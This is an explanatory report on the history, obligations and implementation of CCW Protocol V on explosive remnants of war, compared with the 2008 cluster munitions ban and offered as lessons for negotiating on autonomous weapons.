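# CCW Protocol V on explosive remnants of war and its lessons for autonomous weapons governance

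## Why did states adopt Protocol V instead of limits on cluster munitions?

Protocol V is an international treaty on explosive remnants of war, which are shells, bombs, grenades and other munitions that stay dangerous after the fighting has stopped. States adopted it in Geneva on 28 November 2003, and it entered into force in November 2006. It requires its parties to clear these munitions from territory they control. It also encourages, but does not require, them to make, store and handle munitions in ways that leave fewer duds. It bans no weapon and has no rule specific to cluster munitions, although by 2003 UN relief agencies regarded these as the deadliest source of explosive remnants. A separate treaty process banned cluster munitions in 2008.

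Protocol V belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. The convention's rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols, and a member can choose not to join a new one. Before 2003 there were four, covering mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and weapons that wound with undetectable fragments. About 90 states belonged to the convention at the time, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Supporters of a new rule therefore have to work out early what the most reluctant military power will accept.

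An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. CCW members have discussed such weapons since 2014.

### Why cluster munitions leave so many duds

Explosive remnants of war include unexploded ordnance, which was fired or dropped but failed to explode, and abandoned ordnance, which retreating armies left behind. Protocol V excludes mines and booby traps because other treaties already covered them. *A new protocol on explosive remnants of war* cites a survey that found explosive remnants in at least 82 countries and 10 territories. Louis Maresca, who wrote the paper, was a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which did the most to start the negotiations.

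Cluster munitions leave large numbers of explosive remnants because a single bomb, shell or rocket scatters tens, hundreds or even thousands of small explosive submunitions over a wide area, and some fail to explode. Many older types had high failure rates, sometimes above 20 percent, according to *Contending With Explosive Remnants of War* by Chris Sanders, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Protocol V talks. The United Nations' *Acta resumida de la segunda sesión* (2004) records that a spokesman for the UN's humanitarian agencies gave a range of 5 to 30 percent in November 2003.

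Even a low failure rate leaves many live duds. An American CBU-87 bomb holds 202 submunitions, so a 5 percent failure rate leaves about ten duds per bomb and a 30 percent rate about sixty. NATO dropped an estimated 1,765 cluster bombs containing about 295,000 submunitions in its 1999 air war against Yugoslavia, according to *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of cluster munition diplomacy (Borrie 2009). The same failure rates would mean between about 15,000 and 90,000 duds. The fuze in the CBU-87's submunitions also made duds extremely sensitive to disturbance.

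### Kosovo and the proposals of 2000

A 1983 report by the UN's environment programme drew attention to leftover munitions. The General Assembly passed resolutions, but no rules followed. The war in Kosovo revived the subject. NATO had presented its campaign there as a rescue of civilians, but on 7 May 1999 a strike that it said was aimed at the airport in Niš, Serbia, scattered submunitions around the city hospital and a residential suburb, killing 14 people. After the war, a UN-led centre in Kosovo made it possible for the first time to systematically gather data on what cluster munitions did to civilians.

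The ICRC drew on the Kosovo experience for a study published in 2000. Maresca reports that weapons other than anti-personnel mines caused more than two-thirds of the civilian casualties from leftover munitions there, and that submunitions were a particular problem. The ban on anti-personnel mines that most countries had just agreed to in 1997 therefore did not cover the weapons that caused most of these casualties.

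Early in 2000 the ICRC met informally with the British non-governmental organisation (NGO) later called Landmine Action to discuss cluster bombs. Both thought that a broader approach, covering all unexploded and abandoned ordnance, might make more progress. Each then published work on submunitions and called for a moratorium on their use. In September the ICRC put the matter to government experts at Nyon, near Geneva. Many of them thought a moratorium would be hard to achieve because submunitions had clear military value, but the experts agreed that somebody should act on explosive remnants, which served no military purpose. This difference in military value is why states later adopted Protocol V instead of limits on cluster munitions.

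In the formal proposal it presented to CCW members that December, the ICRC already asked for less than a moratorium. It wanted a new protocol on all explosive ordnance except anti-personnel mines. Users of munitions would have to clear what remained or pay for the clearance, give technical information to clearance teams, and warn civilians. The proposal also included a ban, for submunitions only, on attacking military targets located among concentrations of civilians. The ICRC argued that submunitions needed their own rule because they fall freely over a wide area and are hard to direct at a target. Borrie thinks such a rule might have kept NATO from attacking the airport at Niš.

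Switzerland proposed that all new submunitions carry a self-destruct mechanism, which blows up the device if the main fuze fails, and a self-deactivation feature, which leaves it unable to explode, for instance because a battery has run down. The Swiss paper set a reliability standard of at least 98 percent. One observer quoted by Borrie found this a little self-serving, since Swiss military experts were saying informally that their own submunitions already failed no more than 2 percent of the time.

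The proposed limit on where armies could use submunitions would have protected people during attacks as well as afterwards, whereas the proposed design standard would have reduced the number of duds without protecting anyone from the submunitions that worked. Neither proposal would have banned cluster munitions, and hardly anybody was asking for a ban. The Mennonite Central Committee, an NGO that had worked with bombed communities in Laos, wanted a complete ban. But Vietnam Veterans of America, prominent in the campaign against landmines, told CCW delegates in September 2001 that there was no case that a ban would reduce civilian casualties. It expected armies to turn to single large warheads instead. Borrie writes that at this stage there was "virtually no talk" among governments of outlawing cluster munitions.

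### How the mandate narrowed

The Netherlands found 26 co-sponsors, including the United States, for a paper on how to discuss explosive remnants of war. In December 2001 the CCW's Second Review Conference, a stocktaking meeting of all the members, set up a Group of Governmental Experts. This is the CCW's usual kind of working group and is open to every member. Its mandate on explosive remnants was broad enough to cover both the ICRC's restriction and the Swiss design standard. The experts were to consider which munitions caused the problem, what technical improvements might help (the text mentioned submunitions), whether existing humanitarian law was adequate, what warning and clearance should involve, and how states might assist each other.

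The group met for five weeks in 2002, and both proposals met opposition. China, Russia and Pakistan had reservations about the cost of self-destruct and self-deactivation features, and about having to destroy or alter existing stocks. According to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Agree to Negotiate on Explosive Remnants of War*, China argued at the end of the year that many countries lacked the money and technology for such features. Russia and the United States led the opposition to the ICRC's proposed restriction, arguing that existing law on targeting was adequate and that armies needed to apply it better.

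The cost objection was harder to answer. Switzerland had asked only about new submunitions, but a state that accepts a safety standard for new weapons will soon face questions about the old ones in its depots. The argument from existing law looks weaker. Borrie points out that in the Balkans, cluster munitions caused serious problems even when used by modern, professional forces who knew the rules. But the CCW works by consensus, so even a weak objection could block an agreement if a state held to it firmly.

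During 2002, support grew on all sides for general rules on clearing explosive remnants, sharing information and warning civilians, partly because such rules would not single out any weapon. That December, the CCW's member states therefore told their group of governmental experts to negotiate an instrument on "post-conflict remedial measures of a generic nature". "Post-conflict" excluded rules on how armies use a weapon in battle, "remedial" excluded rules on how manufacturers design it, and "generic" meant that no munition would get a rule of its own.

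The United Nations' *Procedural Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2003) reproduces the full mandate, which had two further parts. The mandate let negotiators explore whether to add preventive measures to make munitions more reliable, but only as generic, voluntary best practices. It left the adequacy of existing law and the design of particular munitions, "including sub-munitions", to further discussions "separate from the negotiations". Sanders later wrote that states had not judged these two subjects ripe for negotiation.

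The United Nations' *Summary Record of the 2nd Meeting* (2003) reports that a representative of Landmine Action, speaking for 33 NGOs including her own, welcomed the negotiations but said the groups did not understand why states had refused to negotiate binding restrictions on certain weapons. Human Rights Watch told the same meeting that a protocol on clearing up explosive remnants could not fully solve the problem without a second protocol on design and targeting.

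Splitting the subject in this way was a sensible decision by the chair if the aim was to have a treaty within a year or so. One veteran diplomat had predicted that the drafting would take at least six years. But the split sent the harder questions to a group with no mandate to negotiate, and the states most willing to compromise on clearance no longer had to trade it for progress on cluster munitions.

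### The three sessions of 2003

With cluster munitions set aside, the main dispute in 2003 was over legal form. The December mandate used the word "instrument", which had suited everyone because it left that question open. The United States read it as allowing a non-binding result. Most other members took it to mean a protocol, and a United Nations press release described the planned text as legally binding.

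Delegates at the first session, from 10 to 14 March, worked from a Dutch outline. Boese reports in *Talks Focus on Coping With Bombs When the Shooting Stops* that Edward Cummings, who led the American delegation, announced a "comprehensive objection to all language that implies a legal character", including the verb "shall". The United States wanted a political document listing practices that governments intended to follow. It said a binding text would take longer to negotiate and might drive some countries away. Britain suggested a hybrid of the two.

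Days later the invasion of Iraq began, and American and British forces used cluster munitions on a large scale. Sanders cites an estimate of at least 90,000 duds. The war drew much more attention to cluster munitions, but the mandate was already fixed. The draft that the Netherlands circulated in May had eleven articles, nearly all of them about what to do after a conflict. It repeatedly used "shall" and included a "right to seek and receive assistance", both of which Cummings had said he would not accept. By the end of the June session the United States was "virtually alone" in wanting a non-binding text, according to Arms Control Today's *Status of ERW Instrument Remains Uncertain*, though some diplomats suspected that other governments were keeping quiet to avoid disagreeing with Washington in public. The negotiators agreed to finish the wording before settling its legal status.

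In the final session, from 17 to 24 November, the experts received a text to accept or reject as it stood, with a warning that any further amendment would probably cause it to fail. Sanders recalls that many delegations feared the failure of such an advanced draft would endanger the CCW itself. The United States still preferred a political document but said it would not block a binding one. *Pact on Battlefield Munitions Reached*, by Boese, notes that the United States could have stopped the protocol alone. Cummings told Boese in December that Washington had not wanted to upset the countries that preferred a binding text, and that the agreement already matched American policy and practice.

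The second reason probably mattered more than the first. According to Maresca, the United States agreed only after a number of amendments to key provisions, and the wording on what a state owes for munitions it has left on another state's territory developed from an American proposal. Under that wording, states are to help "where feasible". Similar phrases appear throughout the provisions on assistance, and Boese judged that they let governments interpret their responsibilities broadly. The United States gave way on the form of the text when little in the content still worried it.

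France had a different objection, which was to putting voluntary advice on making and storing munitions in the same treaty as binding duties. It accepted the advice itself but wanted the article on prevention taken out. Sanders thought the objection overlooked precedent, since both the CCW's own amended protocol on mines and the 1997 mine ban mixed such advice with binding duties. The negotiators responded to France's concern by adding a preamble, the only one in any CCW protocol. As printed in the UK government's *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War* (2023), it describes the parties as "willing to address generic preventive measures, through voluntary best practices". This compromise kept prevention in the protocol while making clear that the advice was voluntary.

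### What was never on the table

No proposal to ban cluster munitions was before the negotiators of Protocol V in 2003. The protocol does leave out a ban, but it is misleading to say, as people sometimes do, that states adopted it in place of one. Boese reported in March that Norway and Austria favoured negotiating a ban and that the United States strongly opposed it, but the mandate gave supporters no opportunity to propose one. Even the Dutch government, which had done more than any other to get the protocol written, did not want a ban. Its foreign minister opened the founding meeting of the Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of NGOs, on 13 November. He said that he would support binding technical standards for cluster munitions, that a moratorium was not attainable for the time being, and that some countries found even technical standards too much.

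CCW members clashed openly over whether to adopt a mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions in 2004, which Human Rights Watch and other groups had requested. Supporters included Austria, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, while China, Pakistan, Russia and the United States were among those who blocked it, according to Human Rights Watch (2003). The members settled for another year of talks on existing law and munition design. On 27 November, the day before the protocol's adoption, the UN's humanitarian agencies repeated their call for a moratorium on cluster munitions. The new coalition's speaker told the same meeting that 39 CCW members stocked or used the weapon, and any one of those members could have blocked a rule against it.

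## What does Protocol V require, what does it only encourage, and has it been carried out?

Protocol V requires parties to clear explosive remnants from territory they control, help clear those they leave elsewhere, record the munitions they fire and share that information. Steps to make munitions fail less often are voluntary. Most of the large military powers have joined, but about four in ten parties file no report in an average year, and there is little evidence that the protocol has changed what armies do.

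The UK government's published text has eleven articles and a three-part Technical Annex. Protocol V covers civil wars as well as wars between states, but only remnants on the land or internal waters of its parties. The main duties also exclude remnants that were there before the affected country joined. Laos joined in 2012, so those duties do not cover the bombs that American aircraft dropped there in the 1960s and 1970s.

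### Clearance

Article 3 requires whoever controls the territory to survey the threat, set priorities, mark and clear the remnants, and raise the money for it. Maresca notes that no earlier treaty on the conduct of war had clearly required anyone to clear munitions other than landmines. The work must happen "after the cessation of active hostilities and as soon as feasible". According to Maresca, this does not mean waiting for a peace treaty. But "as soon as feasible" sets no deadline, so a poor government could take decades without clearly breaking the rule.

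An army that fired into territory it does not control must provide technical, financial, material or human help "where feasible", either directly or through a body such as the United Nations. Earlier drafts required it only "to cooperate". The ICRC objected that this was less than the CCW already required for landmines, and that each side would probably accuse the other of not cooperating and do nothing. The final wording is stronger, but it sets no minimum and names nobody to decide what is feasible, so in practice the army that fired decides. Maresca wrote that the negotiators meant such phrases to allow for places that were still insecure, not to create loopholes, though he accepted that abuse of them could undermine the protocol.

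### Recording and sharing information

Clearance teams mostly learn where the dangerous areas are from accidents and local people. Article 4 is meant to give them this information sooner. Parties must record, "to the maximum extent possible and as far as practicable", the explosive ordnance they use or abandon. Once active hostilities end, they must pass this information on "without delay" to whoever controls the area, but only as far as practicable and "subject to these parties' legitimate security interests".

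The security exception matters most for fuzes. *Identifying and addressing challenges to implementation of Article 4 of Protocol V* (ICRC, 2013) summarises a 2012 ICRC meeting of military officers and clearance specialists on the article. One clearance expert explained that in a crowded city like Tripoli it is not always safe to blow up a dud where it lies, but a team that knows how the fuze works can sometimes disarm the dud and take it away. An American officer said his government regards disarming procedures as sensitive and as work for governments.

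Part 1 of the Technical Annex, which is voluntary, lists what a party should record under Article 4: the areas targeted, the approximate number and type of munitions, and the general location of known and probable duds. Article 4 itself says only that parties "should have regard to" this list, so a binding duty depends on voluntary guidance for most of its content. Maresca argues that a party cannot carry out the article effectively unless its records match the list. At the 2012 meeting, one government expert stressed that the annex was voluntary and said that states would decide for themselves what data to provide.

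France's armed forces, for example, had decided not to record the use of explosive ordnance by infantry units because, as a French officer put it, no state could expect soldiers to write down details under enemy fire. The units were still to note at least the area of the fighting. Most of the experts thought that leaving out all infantry weapons was incompatible with Article 4, and the ICRC afterwards recommended recording every type of explosive munition, in whatever detail circumstances allowed. Maresca and the ICRC have the better argument. The article's stated purpose for recording is to speed up clearance, and a clearance team can do little with a record that leaves out the type and number of munitions. The qualifiers more easily excuse an imprecise record than an advance decision to keep no records for a whole class of weapons.

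### Protection, assistance and training

Article 5 requires parties to take "all feasible precautions" to protect civilians from remnants in territory they control. These may include warnings, risk education, fencing and monitoring. The definition of "feasible" includes military considerations, so a commander could argue that military needs justify delaying the fencing. Part 2 of the annex recommends, for example, that warning signs should use markings local people recognise and show clearly which side of the boundary is safe. Under Article 6, a party must protect, "as far as feasible", humanitarian organisations working with its consent and, if they ask, tell them about the remnants it knows of.

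Article 8 requires each party "in a position to do so" to help with clearance, risk education and the care of victims, and to contribute to trust funds. The text gives no criteria for deciding who is in such a position. Article 7 deals with older remnants. Austria, Brazil, China and Pakistan had wanted the protocol to address these, while Italy, France and Japan wanted to keep them out of its main rules. The compromise gives affected states a right to "seek and receive assistance, where appropriate", and requires others to help "as necessary and feasible". Maresca says negotiators did not intend this as an absolute obligation on the parties to earlier wars.

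Article 11 contains the duty with the fewest qualifiers. Each party must make its armed forces issue suitable instructions and train their personnel, and the wording does not limit this to what is feasible. Most of the experts at the 2012 meeting agreed that a state must set up its recording system in peacetime, although one insisted that the duty began only with military operations. Parties are to consult each other if they disagree about the protocol, and under Article 10 they hold conferences to review how it is working, but the protocol provides for no inspections or penalties.

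### What the protocol only encourages

Article 9 says that each party "is encouraged" to take generic preventive measures, which the negotiating mandate had kept voluntary. Part 3 of the annex describes the measures, which run through the whole life of a munition:

- **Manufacture:** design production for the greatest reliability, apply certified quality control, and test new munitions by live firing over a range of conditions.
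- **Storage and transport:** use protective containers and controlled environments where necessary, and move munitions in ways that limit damage.
- **Monitoring of stocks:** log when each batch was made, where it has been and in what conditions, test samples periodically, and adjust the expected shelf life in light of the results.
- **Training and transfer:** train everyone who handles, transports or uses the munitions, and check that a state receiving a type for the first time can store, maintain and use it correctly.
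- **Future production:** look for ways to make the next generation more reliable.

This is sensible advice, because a shell that was sound when it left the factory can still fail after years in a damp depot. But part 3 sets no maximum failure rate, so it is hard to show that a state aiming for "the highest possible reliability" has fallen short. Part 3 also does not mention the self-destruct and self-deactivation features that Switzerland had wanted on new submunitions.

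### A hypothetical example

Suppose State A and State B are both parties to Protocol V. State A fires 10,000 munitions into territory held by State B, and 5 percent fail to explode, leaving 500 duds.

During the fighting, A must record what it fired and where, as far as practicable. When active hostilities end, A must give B this information, except what it withholds on security grounds. B must survey, mark and clear all 500 duds as soon as feasible, even though it fired none of them. Until they are cleared, B must take feasible precautions to keep civilians away. A must help with the clearance where feasible, and other parties must help if they are in a position to do so.

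If A had cut the failure rate to 1 percent by buying better fuzes or retiring its oldest batches, B would have had 100 duds to clear instead of 500. The protocol encourages such steps but does not require them, so even a failure rate of 20 percent, which would leave 2,000 duds, would not in itself breach it.

### Who has joined and who reports

By September 2025 the protocol had 99 parties out of the CCW's 128, according to the United Nations' *Report on the 2025 Meeting of Experts of the High Contracting Parties* (2025). The accession dates in the United Nations' *Final document* (2025) show that the four powers named earlier as blocking talks on cluster munitions in 2003 all joined within seven years: Russia in 2008, the United States and Pakistan in 2009, and China in 2010. India and Ukraine had joined in 2005 and France in 2006. Britain consented only in 2024, the last of the five permanent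 members of the UN Security Council to do so. Israel, Japan and Türkiye still attend as observers. Membership is broad for a weapons treaty, in good part because the protocol requires little of arms manufacturers.

By the time the experts met, 59 parties had filed a national report for 2024, which matches the long-run average of 60 percent a year. Seventeen parties have reported every year and 24 never have. The large military powers among the parties file reports. The United Nations document calls annual reporting an obligation, although Article 10 only lists it among the matters that conferences are to consider.

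A filed report may also contain very little. The CCW's support staff analysed parties' reports on Article 4 and found that some gave only generalities. Others said the article did not apply to them because their own territory was uncontaminated, apparently confusing the duty to record the munitions they use with the duty to clear explosive remnants. The coordinator who reviewed the reports concluded that there was "a low level of implementation of Article 4". One expert pointed out in 2012 that no body has the staff or the mandate to check the reports systematically.

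### Recording in practice

Some armies have put systems in place to record the munitions they use. Ireland set up a working group after it joined the protocol, tested a prototype recording system with one brigade, and introduced the system throughout its forces in 2011. Soldiers fill in an electronic form giving the weapon, the fuze type, the number of rounds and the point of impact, both in exercises and on operations. Colonel Jim Burke, who described the system, said it had been hard to convince the forces of its importance because it was a significant extra burden.

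The best evidence from actual fighting comes from the 2011 war in Libya. A British officer told the 2012 meeting that when a British Storm Shadow cruise missile failed to reach its target, the military immediately informed clearance agencies and accompanied the team on the ground. France said it had recorded and passed on information as Article 4 requires. A clearance expert confirmed that NATO and the United States had provided data, but credited much of the speed to personal contacts between clearance staff and their former military colleagues.

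It is hard to know how much of this to credit to the protocol. Britain was not a party in 2011. The United States supplied data on its strikes in Kosovo before it joined, and Israel, which has never joined, did the same after the 2006 war in Lebanon. Armies have their own reasons to share such information, since insurgents can make bombs out of duds. The protocol may have made the practice more regular, and the French officer said the protocol had changed attitudes in his forces, which had at first seen it as a serious constraint. It is also unclear whether the protocol required parties to share information about Libya. One government expert argued that parties had to share information with whoever controlled the affected area, even in a country outside the protocol. But Article 1 applies the protocol only to remnants on the territory of its parties, and Libya was not a party.

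### Preventive measures and the recent meetings

Work on preventive measures has produced guidance but few measurable results. A nine-page guide to part 3 of the annex appeared as an addendum to the United Nations' *Report on generic preventive measures* (2009), and the parties adopted the guide as a best practice in November 2010. The following spring, their experts discussed testing and storage. Germany reported that its munitions depots had gone more than 50 years without an accidental explosion. The French official who had led the work on the guide suggested that states compare their experience of using it, but participants considered this "premature", according to the United Nations' *Report on generic preventive measures* (2011).

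In September 2025 the experts heard a presentation on managing ammunition throughout its life that linked poor storage and record-keeping to explosive remnants. The priorities for 2026 do not include this subject. They are membership, Article 4, national reporting, victim assistance and clearance. Russia can prevent any change to the annex's recommendations on prevention because decisions require consensus. The head of its delegation told the annual conference that Russia relies on these recommendations and wants them to stay voluntary (*Выступление руководителя делегации Российской Федерации*, 2025).

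The conference on 10 November 2025 could not agree on its agenda or confirm its rules of procedure, and it did not consider the experts' report. It did approve a final document and plan a one-day meeting of experts for 2026. Other CCW meetings have had similar problems. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025) describes states using procedural arguments to prevent substantial debate at CCW meetings. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that a dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the convention's Seventh Review Conference when it opened on 16 November 2026.

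### The war in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the protocol, so their war ought to be its clearest test. In its *Working Paper* (2025), Ukraine accuses Russia of violating the protocol. It estimates that about 137,000 square kilometres of land and water may be contaminated and need surveying, and it counts 1,345 people killed or wounded by mines, booby traps and explosive remnants since the full-scale invasion began. By the end of October 2025, Ukraine had cleared about 158 square kilometres and destroyed more than a million explosive items.

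Most of the conduct that Ukraine describes, such as laying mines and firing cluster munitions at civilians, falls under other rules. Protocol V excludes mines and does not restrict how an army uses any weapon. The paper does not specify which articles of the protocol Russia has broken. Russia says it carries out the protocol in full. In a second statement to the conference, it reported clearing about 3,200 hectares of its own territory in 2024, plus some land in Laos, but did not mention Ukraine or any sharing of data on strikes there.

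While fighting continues, the protocol requires fairly little of either side. They must record what they fire, take precautions in territory they hold and protect humanitarian organisations. The duties to clear explosive remnants, help the other side clear them and hand over strike data begin only when active hostilities end. Outsiders cannot tell whether Russia is keeping the records that Ukrainian clearance teams will need, and may not find out for years.

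### Does the duty to clear give states a reason to prevent duds?

Maresca thought in 2004 that the protocol's binding rules might make up for its voluntary measures. He argued that if states had to clear duds or help clear them, they would have an incentive to prevent them, since prevention seemed cheaper than clearance in the long run. He expected this effect but gave no data, and the UN reports of 2011 and 2025 do not measure it. Testing it would require failure rates for the same kinds of munition before and after states joined, with non-parties for comparison.

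The argument depends on who pays for clearance. Suppose, again hypothetically, that clearing one dud costs $1,000. Cutting the failure rate from 5 to 1 percent prevents four duds for every hundred munitions fired, which saves $4,000, or $40 per munition. If the state that fired them paid for all the clearance, it would be worth spending up to $40 more on each munition to get the lower failure rate. If the state paid only a tenth of the bill, because that was all it considered feasible, the figure would fall to $4. It would be lower still for munitions that might never be fired.

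The incentive should therefore be strongest for an army fighting on its own soil, which has to clear its own duds, and weakest for one that bombs a distant country and leaves. The second situation worried people after Kosovo. The reasons states gave in 2011 for looking after their munitions give little support to Maresca's argument. Germany cited avoiding explosions in depots, and France cited not replacing good munitions too early and withdrawing dangerous ones. The summary of their presentations does not mention the cost of clearance. Armies also want their shells to explode for military reasons, so even a proven fall in failure rates would not show that Protocol V caused it.

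## Does the 2008 cluster munitions ban show that Protocol V was too weak?

The 2008 ban shows that Protocol V was too narrow to deal with cluster munitions. The protocol covers the explosives that armies leave behind, but attacks caused about nine in ten of the cluster munition casualties recorded in 2025. The ban does not show that states could have agreed on a stronger protocol in 2003, and the states whose armies are now confirmed to be using cluster munitions have not joined the ban.

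### The refusal of 2006

For three years after adopting Protocol V, CCW members kept discussing the design of submunitions and the adequacy of existing law, but had no mandate to negotiate on either. The United States and others rejected negotiations on cluster munitions throughout this period, according to *Cluster munitions and the CCW*, a briefing by the British NGO Article 36.

The war in Lebanon in summer 2006 made that position harder to defend. *An Agenda for Action* (2022), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes Israel's use of cluster munitions there as widespread and devastating. The CCW's Third Review Conference opened in Geneva a few months later, on 7 November.

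Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden had already proposed negotiating a binding agreement on the "humanitarian concerns posed by cluster munitions" (reproduced in Human Rights Watch's *Appendix I. Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument*). This wording left open whether the agreement would ban the weapons, set a design standard or limit their use. Support for the proposal grew to 27 countries.

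With three days left, the European Union offered a weaker text, under which a group of experts would recommend further action. The text did not mention negotiations, although Reaching Critical Will noted at the time that 17 of the 27 supporters of the stronger proposal were EU members. Britain submitted its own plan for more expert talks, which Human Rights Watch reproduces in *Appendix II. Proposal for a Mandate on Explosive Remnants of War*. The United States, with British support, blocked the negotiating mandate. On the last day, Norway announced that it would start negotiations outside the CCW.

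### From Oslo to Dublin

Norway's initiative, known as the Oslo Process, took 15 months and five conferences. In Oslo in February 2007, 46 states endorsed the goal of a binding treaty by the end of 2008. More than 100 states took part as the talks moved through Lima, Vienna and Wellington. Norway led the work with a core group of Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru. The core group revised the draft after each conference. UN drafts often print every rival wording in square brackets, including the weakest. The core group did not use brackets, so anyone who disliked a provision had to win support for changing it.

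At the final negotiations on the ban, in Dublin in May 2008, the president of the ICRC told the conference that civilians had suffered because of the "unreliability and inaccuracy" of cluster munitions (Borrie, *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*, 2008). Protocol V contains voluntary guidance on reliability but does not address accuracy.

Only states that had endorsed a declaration at Wellington could take full part in the Dublin conference. Substantive decisions needed a two-thirds majority, so if all 107 participating states had voted, blocking a proposal would have taken 36 of them, whereas a single state can block one in the CCW. The conference never needed a vote, and on 30 May it adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions by acclamation. The treaty entered into force on 1 August 2010.

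### The CCW tries again

The Oslo Process also affected the CCW. In 2007 the United States dropped its opposition to negotiating on cluster munitions in the CCW and called for a mandate to do so, a change that Article 36 attributes to the talks Norway had started. But by then most CCW members were concentrating on the Oslo Process, and the CCW's own work made little progress until 2010.

In November 2011, the CCW's Fourth Review Conference considered a draft protocol on cluster munitions, backed by the United States. Global Issues' *U.S. Leads Challenge to Ban on Cluster Munitions* (2011) reported that the draft would have allowed states to go on using, making and trading cluster munitions produced after 1980. A group of 29 states, including Austria, Mexico, Norway and Laos, objected that it did not adequately address the humanitarian problem. In a statement summarised in Article 36's *Strong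 resistance to US-led effort to permit cluster bomb use*, they warned that such a text could undermine the CCW itself. The conference did not adopt the draft, and the CCW has never produced rules specific to cluster munitions.

This time the consensus rule helped the supporters of a ban, who could block a protocol that would have given legal cover to weapons they had just outlawed. But as a result, the military powers outside the ban did not have to give up even their oldest cluster munitions.

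### How the two treaties compare

| | Protocol V (2003) | Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | None | Use, development, production, stockpiling and transfer, and helping others to do these things |
| Stockpile destruction | Not required | Within eight years |
| Clearance | "As soon as feasible" | Within ten years, though states can request extensions |
| Victims | Parties "in a position to do so" must help | Parties must provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support, and help victims take part in social and economic life |
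| Weapons covered | All explosive ordnance except mines, booby traps and similar devices, once it has become a remnant | Cluster munitions only, both before and after use |
| Rule for adopting the text | Consensus | Two-thirds majority, if a vote is needed |
| Parties | 99 (September 2025) | 112 (September 2026) |

The ban is stricter on almost every point, but it does not replace Protocol V. If an army leaves unexploded mortar rounds in a village, only Protocol V applies to them. The ban covers cluster bombs that an army stockpiles but has never used, which Protocol V does not.

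The ban also requires Laos to clear the submunitions that the United States dropped in the 1960s and 1970s, which Protocol V's main duties do not cover. In 2025, Laos accounted for most of the land that parties to the ban released from suspicion of cluster munition contamination.

### What the ban has achieved

The Cluster Munition Coalition publishes an annual survey, the Cluster Munition Monitor. Its summary of the 2026 edition, carried by Mines Action Canada (2026), reports that 42 parties to the ban have destroyed all their declared stockpiles, which contained 1.49 million cluster munitions and 179 million submunitions. At the failure rates of 5 to 30 percent that the UN gave in 2003, firing all those submunitions would have left between 9 and 54 million duds. Protocol V would have allowed armies to keep and use all of these weapons, though most might never have left their depots.

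Clearance has gone more slowly. Of the 28 parties that have reported contamination, 18 have finished, up from seven at the previous review conference, according to a draft review by the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026). The mine clearance charity MAG (2026) reports that nine more countries could finish by 2031 if they get enough money. That funding is uncertain because the United States froze its foreign aid in February 2025 and other large donors have cut back. In Laos, the main long-term project for helping victims closed after losing its American funding.

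No party is confirmed to have used cluster munitions since the treaty was adopted. The most serious doubt concerns Mali, which is a party. Investigators have not established who used cluster munitions in the north of the country in May 2026. Mine Action Review, which tracks clearance work, thinks Africa Corps, a Russian force supporting Mali's army, may have supplied them. It argues that Mali would be responsible under the treaty even if Africa Corps personnel had fired them.

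The record is much worse outside the treaty, where states still use and produce cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as users between mid-2025 and mid-2026. It also reports evidence of new production in nine countries, including China, India, Russia and South Korea. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions, but production has since resumed under a contract with the US Department of Defense. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that the US State Department told Congress in August 2026 of a planned delivery of nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions.

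The Cluster Munition Coalition counted at least 1,063 people killed or injured by cluster munitions in 2025, one of its highest annual totals. Attacks accounted for 946 of them and remnants for 117. Even perfect compliance by every party to Protocol V could have prevented only some of the 117 remnant casualties. A ban on use could have prevented the rest, but only if the countries using the weapons had joined it. At least 927 of the casualties were in Ukraine, where both sides have joined Protocol V but not the ban.

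### Lithuania leaves

Lithuania became the first state to withdraw from the ban, on 6 March 2025 (Cluster Munition Monitor, *Major Findings*, 2025). According to Mines Action Canada, it cited national security at a time of rising regional tension. Lithuania had been an early supporter of action on cluster munitions, as one of 25 states that issued a joint declaration at the 2006 Review Conference (Human Rights Watch, *Appendix III. Declaration on Cluster Munitions*).

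Lithuania's departure has not led to widespread withdrawals from the ban, and Vanuatu joined in September 2025. But Lithuania's decision shows that a state can support a ban when it feels safe and change its mind when it does not. Protocol V is less vulnerable to such reversals because it does not require a threatened state to give up any weapon.

The ban's Third Review Conference met in Laos from 14 to 18 September 2026. A draft of the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026) says that the parties "deeply regret" the withdrawal and fear it might set a precedent. The conference agreed on a new five-year action plan, which CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026) describes as stronger on environmental risks than the last one. According to a Cambodian official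 quoted in Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026), the conference condemned any use of cluster munitions by anyone.

### The argument for leaving the CCW

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic wrote in 2022 that Protocol V "ignored" growing concerns over cluster munitions, including their effects over a wide area during attacks. That is a fair description of the text but less fair to the negotiators, who had argued about submunitions in 2002 before their mandate set the subject aside. When the CCW failed again in 2006, willing states negotiated outside it and had a strong treaty within two years. Human Rights Watch and the clinic drew on this history to argue that, after more than eight years of CCW talks on autonomous weapons, governments should do the same for those weapons, either on their own or through the UN General Assembly.

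They credit four features that the Oslo Process shared with the negotiations for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. One is a common purpose. States had to endorse the aim of a ban before negotiating its terms, so none of them could spend the negotiations arguing that existing law was enough.

Another feature is the option to vote. Even when states try to agree on everything, objectors have a reason to compromise if they could lose a vote. The best evidence that voting matters is the nuclear weapons ban, which had one vote against it and one abstention and would have failed under a consensus rule. Neither the mine ban nor the cluster munitions ban came to a vote.

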